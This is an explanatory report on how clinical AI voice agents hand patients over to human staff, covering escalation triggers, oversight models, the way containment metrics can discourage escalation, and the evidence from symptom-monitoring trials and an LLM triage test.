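# Handing patients from clinical AI voice agents to humans: fallback, escalation and failover

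## What clinical voice agents do and where humans come in

A clinical voice agent is software that talks with patients by phone about their care or access to it. Hospitals, clinics and insurers use them to book appointments, renew prescriptions, check on people who have just left hospital and, more recently, take the opening minutes of calls about symptoms. Automated phone lines have existed for decades, but the older ones followed a menu or a fixed script. The newer agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, define them as conversational systems that can understand and produce natural speech in real time.

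An agent on the phone cannot examine anyone or take responsibility for a clinical decision, so every deployment needs a way to hand patients to a person. Escalation means passing a call, or a concern raised in it, to a human who can act on it. Fallback is a broader term that covers whatever serves the patient when the agent cannot or should not continue, such as a human, a recorded menu or a promise to call back. Failover is the switch to a backup route when a technical component stops working. Most of the public figures on agents now in use come from the companies that sell them or from those companies' customers, and the academic papers cited here contain more definitions and warnings than measurements.

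### One call, from ringing to record

A hypothetical 72-year-old man went home two days ago after treatment for heart failure, with a new blood-pressure tablet. A voice agent phones to see how he is. Companies already sell calls like this. HealthEdge (2026), which sells software to health insurers, announced in April that its customers would get post-discharge check-ins from Sage, a voice agent made by Ellipsis Health. Sage would use data from the customers' care-management system and send the outcome back to it.

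The telephony layer dials the number on file and carries the audio. The agent has to confirm who answered before it discusses anything medical. If the patient's son answers and passes the identity check, the agent may give medication instructions to the wrong person and record that it reached the patient.

A speech recognizer then turns the man's words into text. He says he takes fifty milligrams of the new tablet, but the recognizer writes fifteen. His correct dose now looks like an underdose, and the agent may tell him to take more. The recognizer, or a component beside it, must also judge when he has finished speaking. *Transforming healthcare delivery with conversational AI platforms*, a 2025 commentary by Mahajan and Powell, lists this among the unsolved problems of voice agents, along with processing delays and poor audio. If the man says "I feel fine" and pauses for breath before adding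 "except when I lie down", the agent may miss the second part, which a heart-failure nurse would want to know.

The language model receives the text along with the agent's instructions and any information from the medical record. It then produces either the next thing to say or a command to another program. Because it composes each reply afresh, as Mahajan and Powell point out, it can give an answer that no clinician foresaw and that is wrong for this patient. It might mistake his breathlessness for ordinary tiredness after a hospital stay and go on to the next question.

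The other programs, known as tools, look up a medication list, book a visit or transfer the call. If the scheduling system fails to respond to the model's request for a clinic visit tomorrow and the agent confirms the appointment anyway, the man will wait a day for a visit that nobody has booked. A speech synthesizer reads each reply aloud, and if it garbles a drug name, he could take the wrong medicine. Finally, the system records a summary of the call. If the summary reads "patient feels well" and omits his breathlessness, the nurse will have no reason to phone him.

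Errors made early in this chain are hard to spot later. If the recognizer wrongly writes "fifteen", the model receives that text with no sign that the line was noisy, unless the designers also pass along the recognizer's confidence score. Someone who reads the transcript the next day will see a sensible response to "fifteen", and only the recording can show that the caller said a different number.

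### Administrative calls, outbound calls and triage

The harm such an error does and the kind of human who should back up the agent both depend on the purpose of the call.

Administrative calls concern appointments, refills, passwords and opening hours. When the agent can't finish one, a clerk or help-desk worker with access to the same systems usually can, except when the call involves medication. Amazon Connect Health, the patient-call product from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, always sends controlled-substance requests and medication consultations to a pharmacist.

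In outbound monitoring, the agent phones the patient, as in the example above. The patient has not called with a concern and may not volunteer one, and a nurse who can open the chart and call back may need to act on the answers the same day. The nurse's experience also matters. UC San Diego Health uses a voice agent to prepare patients for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy. During the pilot, its staff concluded that ambulatory nurses suited the follow-up calls better than procedural nurses, who lacked experience coordinating care outside the procedure room.

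In symptom triage, the patient calls because something is wrong, and someone has to decide how fast to act. The human here should be a triage nurse or another clinician who can join while the patient is still on the line. Cancer care relies heavily on telephone triage lines. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* (2026) describes them as a safety net between appointments and notes that the UK's specification for chemotherapy services requires specialist advice around the clock. The same paper adds that the reported appropriateness of nurses' triage decisions varies widely. Comparisons between an agent and "a nurse" should therefore not assume that all nurses perform at the same level.

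Patients' calls do not always fit one of these groups. A woman who rings to move an appointment may be doing so because she is too weak to travel. A hospital that buys an agent for scheduling therefore still needs a clinician available to take calls from the scheduling line. Some vendors now sell one agent for all of these calls. Hippocratic AI (2026), for example, markets a product meant to move from scheduling to clinical needs within a single conversation.

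### Three reasons for handing over

An agent may need to hand a call to a human because of clinical risk, because the system has failed, or because the patient wants to speak to a person or no longer trusts the agent. These reasons should be treated separately because each has different signs and may require a different person to take the call, but vendors tend to cover them all with one promise of "seamless" escalation.

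A call can involve clinical risk even when the technology works perfectly, such as when a patient mentions a chest symptom. Red flags are symptoms or statements that require a human or the emergency services, whatever else the patient says. The difficulty is recognizing them. Mahajan and Powell warn that agents may miss high-risk situations or transfer too late when a patient needs immediate help.

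The system can fail even when the patient is well. The line may be bad, the record may not load, or the caller may speak a language the agent does not support. In July 2026, the AWS question-and-answer page for Amazon Connect Health still listed only English. Designers have to choose what the agent does in these cases. *Conversational artificial intelligence HeAlth supporT in Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management (CHAT-AF-S)*, the design paper for an Australian trial of automated calls to people with an irregular heart rhythm, describes a system that rephrases a question and asks again if it could not process the answer. After two attempts, it moves to the next step. For certain questions with numbered answers, such as the rating at the end of the call, patients can press a key instead. Skipping a satisfaction score is harmless, but a missing answer about fainting is a reason for someone to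 phone the patient. A system that has crashed cannot escalate anything, so something outside it has to detect the failure.

Patients may also just prefer to talk to a person. Mahajan and Powell suggest that spam calls and broken chatbots have made patients skeptical, and call for an easy way to opt out. Patients don't need a medical reason to ask for a person, and a receptionist can often help them.

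A call may need a human for several reasons at once. Suppose a caller has said "pressure in my chest" three times over a poor connection and now demands a real person. The call involves a possibly urgent symptom, a communication problem and a request for a human. An operator who logs it as "customer requested agent" and puts it in the general queue has recorded only the least important reason.

### Human in the loop, human on the loop

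Hospitals often reassure patients that there is a "human in the loop". Strictly, this means a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a human "on the loop", the system acts while a person monitors it and can step in. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, but their on-the-loop oversight is asynchronous, with staff reviewing selected conversations shortly afterwards and the software escalating cases that meet preset criteria. They also describe an automated arrangement in which the system does routine work at scale and people handle the cases it escalates.

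A doctor can review a drafted email before it is sent, but reviewing each of a voice agent's replies during a live call is impractical. If an agent speaks forty times and a reviewer needs five seconds to read and approve each reply, the patient hears more than three minutes of added silence. According to Mahajan and Powell, even awkward pauses can undermine trust on a call. The reviewer would also have to stay for the whole call, and could conduct it themselves in that time. Poursoltan and colleagues use patient-facing conversational AI as their example of a setting where reviewing every output before delivery may not be feasible.

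In a 2025 study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, clinicians monitored live conversations between patients and AMIE, a Google chatbot that took medical histories before urgent primary care visits, and could interrupt them. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that none of the 98 conversations analyzed needed a safety stop, although the researchers found one fabricated statement and added clinical clarification in five cases. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could still be about three in a hundred. A hospital that takes thousands of calls a week would need close to one clinician per call in progress to monitor every call this way.

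These labels are used loosely in practice. UC San Diego Health says its endoscopy calls have a clear human-in-the-loop model, but its clinical teams review the outcomes after the calls and follow up where necessary. By the definitions of Poursoltan and colleagues, who work at the same university, that is a human on the loop at most. If the agent gives a patient the wrong bowel-preparation instructions, nobody corrects them during the call, though someone may do so afterwards if the review happens before the patient acts on them.

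### Three deployments in 2026

The voice agent on the Duke Cancer Institute's nurse triage line works close to clinical decisions. Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* on December 3 that the institute was extending the agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations, after a pilot that cut the share of calls routed directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, identifies the agent as Ellipsis Health's Sage and says that the share fell from 75% to 26% and that the agent is projected to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year. Yesil, a physician who writes about health AI, does not say who measured the percentages or made the projection.

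The pilot figures imply that 260 of every 1,000 calls went straight to a nurse, down from 750. Some of the 490 calls that no longer did so were presumably about parking or appointment times, and others may have reached a nurse later, after the agent had taken down the details. The safety of the arrangement depends on how many of the 490 included a symptom that the agent missed. Yesil gives the example of a low-grade fever, which can signal a life-threatening infection in a patient on chemotherapy, and cautions that a drop in calls doesn't show that decisions are safer.

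Amazon's product is less clinical. On November 17, 2026, AWS announced that Amazon Connect Health could manage routine inbound calls by itself, covering appointments, refills and parking questions in one call without a transfer. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that, according to AWS, the agents give no clinical advice and transfer callers to staff if they have an urgent concern, are frustrated or ask for a person. Fierce Healthcare's *AWS offers agentic AI solution to tackle scheduling*, written at the product's launch earlier in the year, adds that each health system can set when and how the handoff happens. Two hospitals with the same software may therefore respond differently to the same statement from a caller.

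AWS reports these performance figures from UC San Diego Health: about one minute saved on a four-minute call, 630 staff hours a week moved from identity checks to other work, and 30% fewer callers hanging up before anyone answers. The figures were already public at the launch, so they mainly reflect caller verification and don't show how well the tasks added in November perform.

Catholic Health, a hospital network on Long Island, put an AI agent from Notable on the help desk for MyChart, its patient portal. The desk took about 5,000 calls a month, at a cost of $10 each. Outsourced human agents handled most of them, and a tenth of callers gave up waiting. Allyson Collins, the network's vice president for digital strategy, reported the results at a conference session she shared with Notable's chief medical officer, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The target was for the AI agent to finish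 30% of calls without a human. It finished 54% on the first day and later 64%.

That 64% is a share of the calls that would otherwise have gone to outsourced agents, according to the session description, Becker's Hospital Review's *Eliminating Patient Hold Times*. Notable's *Faster access for patients with AI-Powered MyChart support* gives 57%, over more than 25,000 calls. The two numbers may cover different periods or count different calls. They come from the customer and the vendor, with no sign of an outside audit.

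### Why containment can work against escalation

The share of calls that an agent finishes without a human is its containment rate, and it is the usual commercial target because it translates directly into savings. Collins projected savings of $360,000 a year, or $30,000 a month. At $10 a call, that roughly corresponds to the agent containing 3,000 calls a month, which is 60% of the help desk's traffic.

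Maximizing the share of calls that end without a transfer to a human is reasonable for forgotten passwords, because a caller the agent fails will probably call again, annoyed but unharmed. On a line where people report symptoms, the same measure is misleading and dangerous to maximize. Every escalation lowers it, including the ones that save a life, while a missed escalation, meaning a call that needed a human and did not get one, raises it.

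Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 callers need a nurse. One agent passes 400 calls to humans, including all 30, and so contains 60% of calls. A second agent passes on 360 calls, including only 20 of the 30. It contains 64% and looks better on the monthly report, but ten patients who need a nurse do not reach one. The first agent, however, hands over 370 calls that do not need a nurse. This over-escalation ties up the staff the 30 are waiting for, so a hospital cannot solve the problem by telling the agent to transfer everyone.

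Catholic Health is now extending voice agents from the help desk to its general patient-access lines, which receive roughly 600,000 calls a year. Early uses include triage and routing. A containment target carried over from password resets would reward the wrong behavior on these lines. Poursoltan and colleagues propose measuring missed and delayed escalations, the follow-up work left to humans, and what happened to the patients afterwards. These take more effort to collect than containment, which the phone system counts automatically. A missed escalation looks the same as a success in the call log, so someone has to listen to the calls the agent closed on its own to find one.

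## When a human follow-up improves outcomes: the trials

Passing calls to nurses takes up their time, so a hospital needs to know whether it helps patients. Researchers have tested this in randomized trials since the 2000s, mostly with interactive voice response, an older technology in which a recorded voice reads fixed questions and the patient answers on the phone's keypad. The clearest results come from trials in people having chemotherapy, whose symptoms tend to flare up at home between clinic visits.

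### The Symptom Care at Home trial of 2017

Mooney, Beck and colleagues (2017), in *Automated home monitoring and management of patient‐reported symptoms during chemotherapy*, tested a system called Symptom Care at Home on 358 people starting chemotherapy. All patients were asked to phone an automated line daily and rate any of 11 symptoms they had, such as pain, nausea, fatigue and low mood, from 1 to 10. After reporting, 178 patients got only a reminder to call their oncology team with any concerns, and the researchers told this group that nobody would see their answers. The other 180 heard recorded advice matched to the symptoms they had reported, and a nurse practitioner phoned them that afternoon if their answers crossed a preset threshold.

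Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training, and those in the trial could write prescriptions and open the patient's record. Their software listed guideline treatments for each symptom. Patients were supposed to call by noon, and the nurses called back within a four-hour window, seven days a week. Twenty-nine responses triggered an alert. A rating of 5 or more triggered one, as did a milder pattern such as fatigue of at least 4 on three of the past seven days.

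The main outcome was the sum of the 11 ratings, which could range from 0 to 110. It averaged 8.4 in the group that only reported symptoms and 4.8, or about 43% lower, in the group that also got advice and nurse calls. The second group had 67% fewer days with a severe symptom (5.6 against 16.9) and 39% fewer days on which the worst symptom was moderate (13.2 against 21.8). The difference between the groups appeared within a week. The nurses completed 1,756 calls averaging seven minutes, or a little over an hour per patient across about eleven weeks.

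Patients in the reporting-only group had to contact their oncology team themselves, and they did so only 5% of the time when they rated a symptom 4 or higher, even though every call included a reminder.

Both groups made the same daily report, so reporting alone can't explain the difference, but the recorded advice, the nurse or the combination could. The patients also knew which group they were in, and they reported the outcome themselves on the same call that determined whether a nurse would phone. A patient tired of the afternoon calls could avoid one by pressing 4 instead of 5. That would make the intervention look more effective than it was, though it seems unlikely to account for a gap this large.

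### Taking the intervention apart

*Essential Components of an Electronic Patient-Reported Symptom Monitoring and Management System* (Mooney, Gullatte and colleagues, 2024) examined which parts of the system mattered. The researchers randomly assigned chemotherapy patients in Utah and Georgia to five groups, and 757 people reported symptoms at least once. All five groups had the same daily phone line but got different help afterwards. Lower scores are better.

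| Group | Recorded coaching | Nurse practitioner calls | Other features | Mean daily symptom burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Activity tracker with its readings hidden from the patient | 6.42 |
| 2 | Yes | No | Activity tracker with visible readings | 6.94 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Nurses relied on their own judgment | 5.13 |
| 4 | No | Yes | Nurses used decision-support software | 5.22 |
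| 5 | Yes | Yes | Nurses used decision-support software | 4.56 |

Groups 1 and 2 differed only in whether patients could see their activity readings. Those who could scored slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance. Comparing groups 3 and 4 tests the software that guided the nurse practitioners, and the difference was a negligible 0.10 points. Different nurse practitioners served these two groups, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the people using it.

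The nurse-only groups did better than the coaching-only groups in all four possible pairings, by 1.20 to 1.81 points. Because these pairings swap one kind of help for another, they don't show how much each adds to the other. Adding coaching to nurse calls (group 5 against group 4) lowered the burden by 0.66 points, with a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, of 0.14 to 1.19. Adding nurse calls and their software to coaching (group 5 against group 1) lowered it by 1.86 points, with an interval of 1.30 to 2.41, which is nearly three times the reduction from adding coaching.

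A gain of 0.66 is small on a scale that runs to 110. Mooney and colleagues argue that it still matters over months of treatment, because even mild symptoms can lead people to stop chemotherapy.

Every group in the 2024 trial received at least one of the two kinds of help, because the researchers already knew from the 2017 trial that the full system worked and thought it wrong to assign anyone to usual care. As a result, the 2024 trial cannot show whether coaching helps by itself, or by how much. Patients without coaching might have reported a score well above group 1's 6.42, or the same score.

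The trial also couldn't test the paper's suggestion of "potential synergy" between coaching and nurse calls, because it had no group that received neither. Synergy would mean that the two together do more than the sum of their separate effects, which can't be measured without such a group. The reporting-only score of 8.4 from 2017 allows a rough calculation. Against that baseline, coaching alone would lower the score by about 2 points, nurse calls with the software by about 3.2, and everything together by about 3.8. The combined effect is less than the sum of the separate effects, so the two kinds of help would partly duplicate each other. This is weak evidence because it compares different patients across two trials, although patients who received the full system scored much the same in both (4.8 and 4.6).

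### Alerts that changed little

The same research group had earlier tried a simpler design, reported in *Automated monitoring of symptoms during ambulatory chemotherapy and oncology providers’ use* (Mooney, Beck and colleagues, 2014). They asked 250 chemotherapy patients to phone a similar line each day. In the treatment group, a moderate or severe symptom triggered an email to the patient's own oncologist and oncology nurse, who were responsible for any follow-up. More than 80% of these clinicians rated the alerts useful, but they rarely contacted the patients. Symptoms changed by almost the same amount in both groups, with a mean difference of 0.06 points.

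According to the later paper by Mooney and colleagues, the system sent 1,028 alerts, and 457 of them included at least one symptom rated 8 or higher. Clinicians initiated 20 contacts, about one for every fifty alerts. In interviews afterwards, they said that they had prescribed the best symptom treatment at the start of chemotherapy and expected little from changing it. They also said they lacked the time for follow-up calls and were not paid adequately for them.

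Software can raise an alert reliably and cheaply. Acting on the alert requires a person to read it, speak to the patient and change the treatment if necessary. A vendor that reports how many concerns its agent "escalated" may be counting every alert raised, whether or not anyone acted on it.

The Tele-HF trial had disappointing results even though its protocol required a human response to flagged reports. *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) describes the trial, which enrolled 1,653 people recently hospitalized with heart failure, at 33 cardiology practices across the United States. Half of them were to phone an automated line daily to report their weight and symptoms. Certain answers raised a flag, and the practice then had to contact the patient and document what it did. Every two to three weeks, staff at a coordinating center checked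 for flags with no documented response and followed up with those practices.

Within 180 days, 52.3% of the monitored patients had died or been readmitted to hospital, compared with 51.5% of those receiving usual care. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.0 percentage points in favor of monitoring to 5.6 against it, so monitoring could have at most a modest benefit.

There were 29,163 flags, with a median of 21 per patient. Chaudhry and colleagues say that cardiologists adjusted medication and referred patients for office visits in response. Nobody knows how often or how quickly they did so, because the practices did not record their responses systematically. Staff reviewed the answers only on weekdays, so a flag from Friday evening could wait until Monday. The trial can't show whether prompt action does little for these outcomes in heart failure or whether the action came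 too late.

### What clinicians did with the alerts

The European eSMART trial set deadlines for clinicians to respond to patients' symptom reports. Maguire, McCann and colleagues (2021), in *Real time remote symptom monitoring during chemotherapy for cancer*, compared standard care with a daily questionnaire on a handheld device in 829 patients at 12 cancer centers. The trial did not use a phone agent. Answers that suggested an emergency, such as a severe infection in a patient with few white blood cells, triggered a red alert, and a clinician had to respond within 30 minutes and contact the patient. Persistent milder symptoms triggered an amber alert, and a clinician had to respond within eight hours but could decide whether a call was necessary.

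Symptom burden, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 0.36 with monitoring and 0.52 without it, a medium effect by the usual statistical convention. As in the 2017 trial, patients also had access to self-care advice, so the result can't be attributed to the clinicians alone.

Clinicians met the deadline for 85% of red alerts and 95% of amber ones. Response time was counted only until a clinician first opened the alert, so these percentages don't show how long patients waited for a call. About 500 red alerts went unopened for more than half an hour.

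The most common result of a red alert was advice on self-care (1,658 cases), followed by referral to an acute oncology team (1,207). Another 77 alerts led to referral to the emergency services, and clinicians recorded no intervention for 178. Symptoms improved in the trial, and advice from a clinician who had just reviewed the patient's answers may be part of the reason. It would therefore be a mistake to count only referrals as useful and treat well over half of the red alerts as false alarms.

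LOLA, a voice assistant from the Spanish company Tucuvi, is closer to the agents that hospitals now buy. It recognizes speech but asks questions that doctors set in advance. In *LOLATAO* (Santamaría, Antón-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), it phoned about 50 patients each month who were taking anticoagulants, which prevent clots, for an irregular heart rhythm. LOLA produced 296 alerts. A doctor decided what to do about them, and 55 interventions followed, a rate of 19%.

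Many of the other alerts probably needed no action. Patients triggered an alert if they reported a missed dose or didn't know how well their recent blood tests had stayed within the target range. The number of alerts held steady over the study, while interventions became less frequent. Santamaría and colleagues say that adjustments improved the assistant and the alert rules, but the same pattern would appear if doctors had grown used to the alerts and stopped responding.

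The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the 55 interventions helped anyone or whether it was safe to leave the rest. None of the patients' emergency visits or hospital stays were related to the anticoagulants, which is mildly reassuring, though this covers only 49 people. The reported saving of 110 doctor hours a year comes from a formula that assumes LOLA is 20% more efficient than a human at follow-up.

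### Does the benefit depend on someone who can act?

The cancer trials suggest that automated reporting helps when a person with the authority to change treatment responds promptly. Mooney and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the value of automated monitoring depends on a timely response from the oncology team. The phone line changed little between their first two trials, but the response grew from 20 contacts to 1,756 completed calls, and the second trial found a benefit. That trial also added recorded coaching, but the 2024 results suggest that the nurses contributed more.

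Patients given symptom surveys also did better in another cancer trial, described in The ASCO Post's *Patient Symptom Surveys Linked to Reduced ER Visits, Improved Survival*. Nurses acted on the survey results more than three-quarters of the time. In the survey group, 34% of patients visited an emergency room, compared with 41% under usual care, and 75% were alive after a year, compared with 69%.

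Other trials offer less support for human follow-up. In a lung cancer trial by Yount and colleagues, nurses contacted patients within a day of an alert, but symptoms did not improve. Mooney and colleagues offered two possible reasons: patients reported weekly instead of daily, and the nurses had no guideline software. The second reason is less convincing since the 2024 trial, in which nurse practitioners did just as well without the software. The 2017 paper also cites work by Given and colleagues, who found that automated monitoring with tailored instructions was as effective as a phone program delivered by nurses.

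The heart failure trials are stronger evidence against the idea that prompt attention from qualified people is enough to improve outcomes. The review *Clinical Effects of Home Telemonitoring in the Context of Diabetes, Asthma* describes the Heart Failure Home Care trial, in which a nurse contacted the patient and notified their physician whenever a patient's weight passed a set limit. Among 315 patients, monitoring made no significant difference to cardiac deaths or readmissions for heart failure. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* describes the German TIM-HF trial, in which experienced specialists and nurses staffed the center day and night. Mortality still did not fall significantly.

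A human response therefore seems to account for much of the benefit in chemotherapy, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit elsewhere. No one has isolated the effects of the responder's authority and speed, which may explain the benefit. The Symptom Care at Home researchers chose nurse practitioners so that prescriptions could change quickly, but they had no comparison group whose nurses couldn't prescribe. Every patient with an alert was due a call the same afternoon, so the trials can't show the effect of calling after ten minutes or two days. A hospital that replaces the nurse practitioner with a call-center nurse who can only leave a message for the oncologist is using a different intervention from the one that worked.

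### Patients, thresholds and adherence

Differences between the patients explain some of the conflict. Chemotherapy causes nausea, pain and mouth sores, which a change of medicine can often relieve within days. The heart failure trials mostly counted deaths and hospital stays, which have many causes and are harder for a phone call to prevent. eSMART showed the same contrast within one trial, as symptoms improved but unplanned admissions did not fall (120 with monitoring and 109 without), and three patients died in each group.

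The type of heart failure patient may matter too. *Testing the Feasibility of Sensor-Based Home Health Monitoring (TEC4Home)* reports that TIM-HF2, the successor to TIM-HF, reduced deaths and days lost to unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays. Both trials used a center staffed around the clock, so staffing alone can't explain why only TIM-HF2 succeeded. The same paper cites a meta-analysis in which patients recently discharged from hospital benefited most. But Tele-HF recruited people within 30 days of a hospital stay and found no subgroup that benefited. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a review of 32 trials with 13,294 patients, found inconsistent effects on deaths and heart failure readmissions.

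Alert thresholds explain less, because clinicians in the 2014 trial rarely responded even to severe symptoms. They made only 20 contacts in total, although 457 of the alerts included a symptom rated at least 8 out of 10. MedPath's *cancer chemotherapy symptom management*, a registry entry that appears to describe that trial, gives a threshold of 4 for severity or distress, slightly lower than the 5 used for a single severity rating in 2017. Raising the threshold would have removed the milder alerts, but it would not have given clinicians the time or motivation to answer the serious ones.

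The number of alerts also depends partly on the response. In the 2017 trial, patients who received coaching and nurse calls met the alert criteria on 19% of their calls, compared with 37% in the reporting-only group. Treating symptoms effectively presumably prevents some later alerts. Gullatte, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Patient–Reported Cancer Symptom Management*, found that alerts were unevenly distributed among 357 patients from the Georgia site of the five-group trial. The median patient had one alert, the average was about five, and one patient had 83.

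Adherence is the third possible explanation, since an automated line can't detect a problem in someone who never calls. In Tele-HF, 14% of the monitored group never phoned. Among those who did, the share calling at least three times a week fell from 90% in the first week to 55% in the last. Patients in the 2017 cancer trial made 90% of their expected calls. *Digital Health Technologies for Post-Discharge Care after Heart Failure Hospitalisation* cites secondary analyses in which patients who complied better also had better outcomes. These analyses are weak evidence, because people may stop calling when they become too ill, and the remaining callers would then have better outcomes even if the calls did nothing.

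Two trials suggest that adherence isn't the main explanation. Patients in the Heart Failure Home Care trial made 97% of the required data transmissions but had no clear benefit. In the five-group cancer trial, patients made only about 70% of their expected calls, yet the nurse groups still did better than the coaching groups. Adherence was similar in all five groups, so it can't explain the differences between them.

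Adherence affects who benefits. In the 2024 trial, 127 of the 884 people who consented never began, and they were more likely to be Black, unmarried or less educated. Gullatte and colleagues found that Black patients reported on 65% of days and White patients on 73%, although both groups improved at a similar rate with the full system. More than a third of each group thought daily calls were too frequent. Tele-HF sent patients a reminder after two missed days, and then a staff member phoned them. A voice agent that escalates only in response to what patients say needs a similar rule for patients who don't answer.

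### From a keypad to a live conversation

Patients can benefit from a nurse's call only if the agent detects their symptoms, and these trials provide little evidence on how well a modern agent does that. On the keypad lines, a patient who pressed 8 for pain triggered an alert every time. An agent built on a large language model has to find the same information in ordinary speech, where the patient may mention the pain in passing or call it something else.

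The timing also differs, because the human in these trials usually phoned back later. A callback the same afternoon is reasonable for nausea or poor sleep, but that delay would be dangerous for new chest pain. The Symptom Care at Home trials did not test whether a nurse who joins the original call does better than one who calls back three hours later.

Monitoring can delay care if patients believe that someone is watching. The Tele-HF researchers considered this the main foreseeable harm of their system and told patients to contact their clinicians directly about anything urgent. Patients may be more likely to believe it when an agent converses naturally and promises to "let the team know", and their care could be delayed if the message then sits unread over a weekend.

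A limited search found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that randomized patients to live escalation from a language-model voice agent. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (July 2026) also notes that little research exists on using such agents to phone patients. Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of AI calls in *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, but studied the calls as a whole rather than the handover.

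*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial, has the closest design. It assigned patients to use a chatbot called PreA alone, with staff support, or not at all before they saw a specialist. Comparing the two PreA groups can show what staff add to the software. But PreA prepared patients for a consultation they were going to have anyway, and the main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication. An equivalent trial for voice agents would give every patient the same agent and vary only what happens once it detects a concern, such as an immediate transfer to a nurse or a call back that afternoon.

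## Deciding when the agent must hand over for clinical reasons

A service has to decide in advance what should trigger a handover to a person. On the keypad lines, a high score was enough to trigger one, but a voice agent has to recognize urgency in conversation. Most of the evidence on how well language models recognize urgency comes from written tests with invented patients. The examples of working triggers come from a trial protocol, two text-based services and a vendor.

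### Writing the triggers

A trigger defines what must happen in a call for a person to take over, and how soon that person must act. Two clinicians who read the same transcript should agree on whether the trigger applied. *Think FAST* (Neary, Fulton and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI weight-loss coach whose makers alerted the patient's clinician to "persistent, severe, or unexpected symptoms". A trained reviewer can apply that wording, but software can't until someone decides how many days make a symptom persistent. The list of alerts also included a weight plateau of two weeks or more, which is much easier to automate.

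Red flags are the simplest triggers because the agent can act on them without context. If a patient reports chest pain, the agent hands the call to a person, even if the patient rang about a refill or parking.

Triggers based on a measured value or a rating need a cut-off. *Coordinating Health Care With Artificial Intelligence–Supported Technology for Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Laranjo, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) lists the cut-offs for AF-Support, a program of automated calls to Australians with an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Patients trigger an alert if they rate their overall health as "poor", say that symptoms affect their daily life "extremely", or rate their confidence with their medication at 1 or 2 out of 7. They also trigger one if they don't take their tablets as instructed, or don't book or attend a family doctor visit within a month of leaving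 hospital. A monitoring team handles alerts within 24 to 48 hours. That is reasonable for missed tablets but far too slow for a stroke, so a list like this needs a separate set of red flags with a faster response. The cut-offs are also hard to reach, since a patient who gives the second-worst rating for overall health triggers no alert.

Some calls become worrying only when the agent puts several remarks together. A patient may mention that she ran out of her anticoagulant last week, and a few minutes later that she keeps dropping her cup. Neither remark alone would meet the cut-off for a handover, but together they could mean a stroke. To catch this, the system has to keep a running record of the call and have a written rule for the combination.

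Questions outside the agent's remit also need a person. *A Conversational Agent Using Natural Language Processing for Postpartum Care* (Leitner, Cutri-French and colleagues, 2025) describes a texting service for new mothers in Philadelphia. If the agent couldn't answer a question about the baby, it sent a fixed reply telling the mother to call the baby's doctor. The wording is safe, but it relies on the mother to make the call, and patients in the 2017 chemotherapy trial rarely acted on a similar reminder. When the agent can't answer a question, it should therefore add a task to a staff member's list.

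The Philadelphia team also didn't let the question-answering system handle some symptoms. Swollen legs are common after birth but can be a sign of a blood clot, so a mother who asked about swelling got a set of triage questions instead of a stock answer. This was a sensible precaution, since the agent's answers were right only 77% of the time in its first six months.

The last kind of trigger is uncertainty about what the patient said. If the answer to a question about bleeding or fainting is still unclear after the agent repeats the question and offers a keypad option, it should treat the answer as a possible yes.

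The table shows a possible short list for calls to people with atrial fibrillation who have just left hospital. The ratings and their response time come from AF-Support. The other entries are examples that a clinical lead would need to check and extend.

| Kind of trigger | What sets it off | How soon a person must act |
|---|---|---|
| Red flag | Chest pain, heavy bleeding, a drooping face, sudden weakness on one side, thoughts of suicide | Immediately |
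| Value outside a limit | Overall health "poor"; symptoms affect daily life "extremely"; medication confidence 1 or 2 out of 7 | Within 24–48 hours |
| Combination | Missed anticoagulant doses plus new clumsiness or trouble finding words | Immediately |
| Outside the remit | A question about stopping the anticoagulant before a tooth extraction | The same day |
| Uncertain hearing | No clear answer about bleeding or fainting after a repeat and the keypad option | During the call |

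A caller who asks for a person should get one without meeting any of these conditions.

### How language models miss urgent cases

In the best-known test of AI triage in 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues assessed ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), they wrote 60 patient descriptions and ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and what relatives had said. The product had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

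Those 64 responses came from only four descriptions of two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. It did badly when the danger lay in how the illness would progress. In the asthma case, it listed a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, then gave reasons not to worry, including that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

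Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that reassurance from family or friends could change the advice. In borderline cases, where two adjacent levels were both acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. Most of the new recommendations were still clinically acceptable. Even so, patients say things like "my wife thinks it's nothing" on the phone, so a voice agent's test set should include such remarks.

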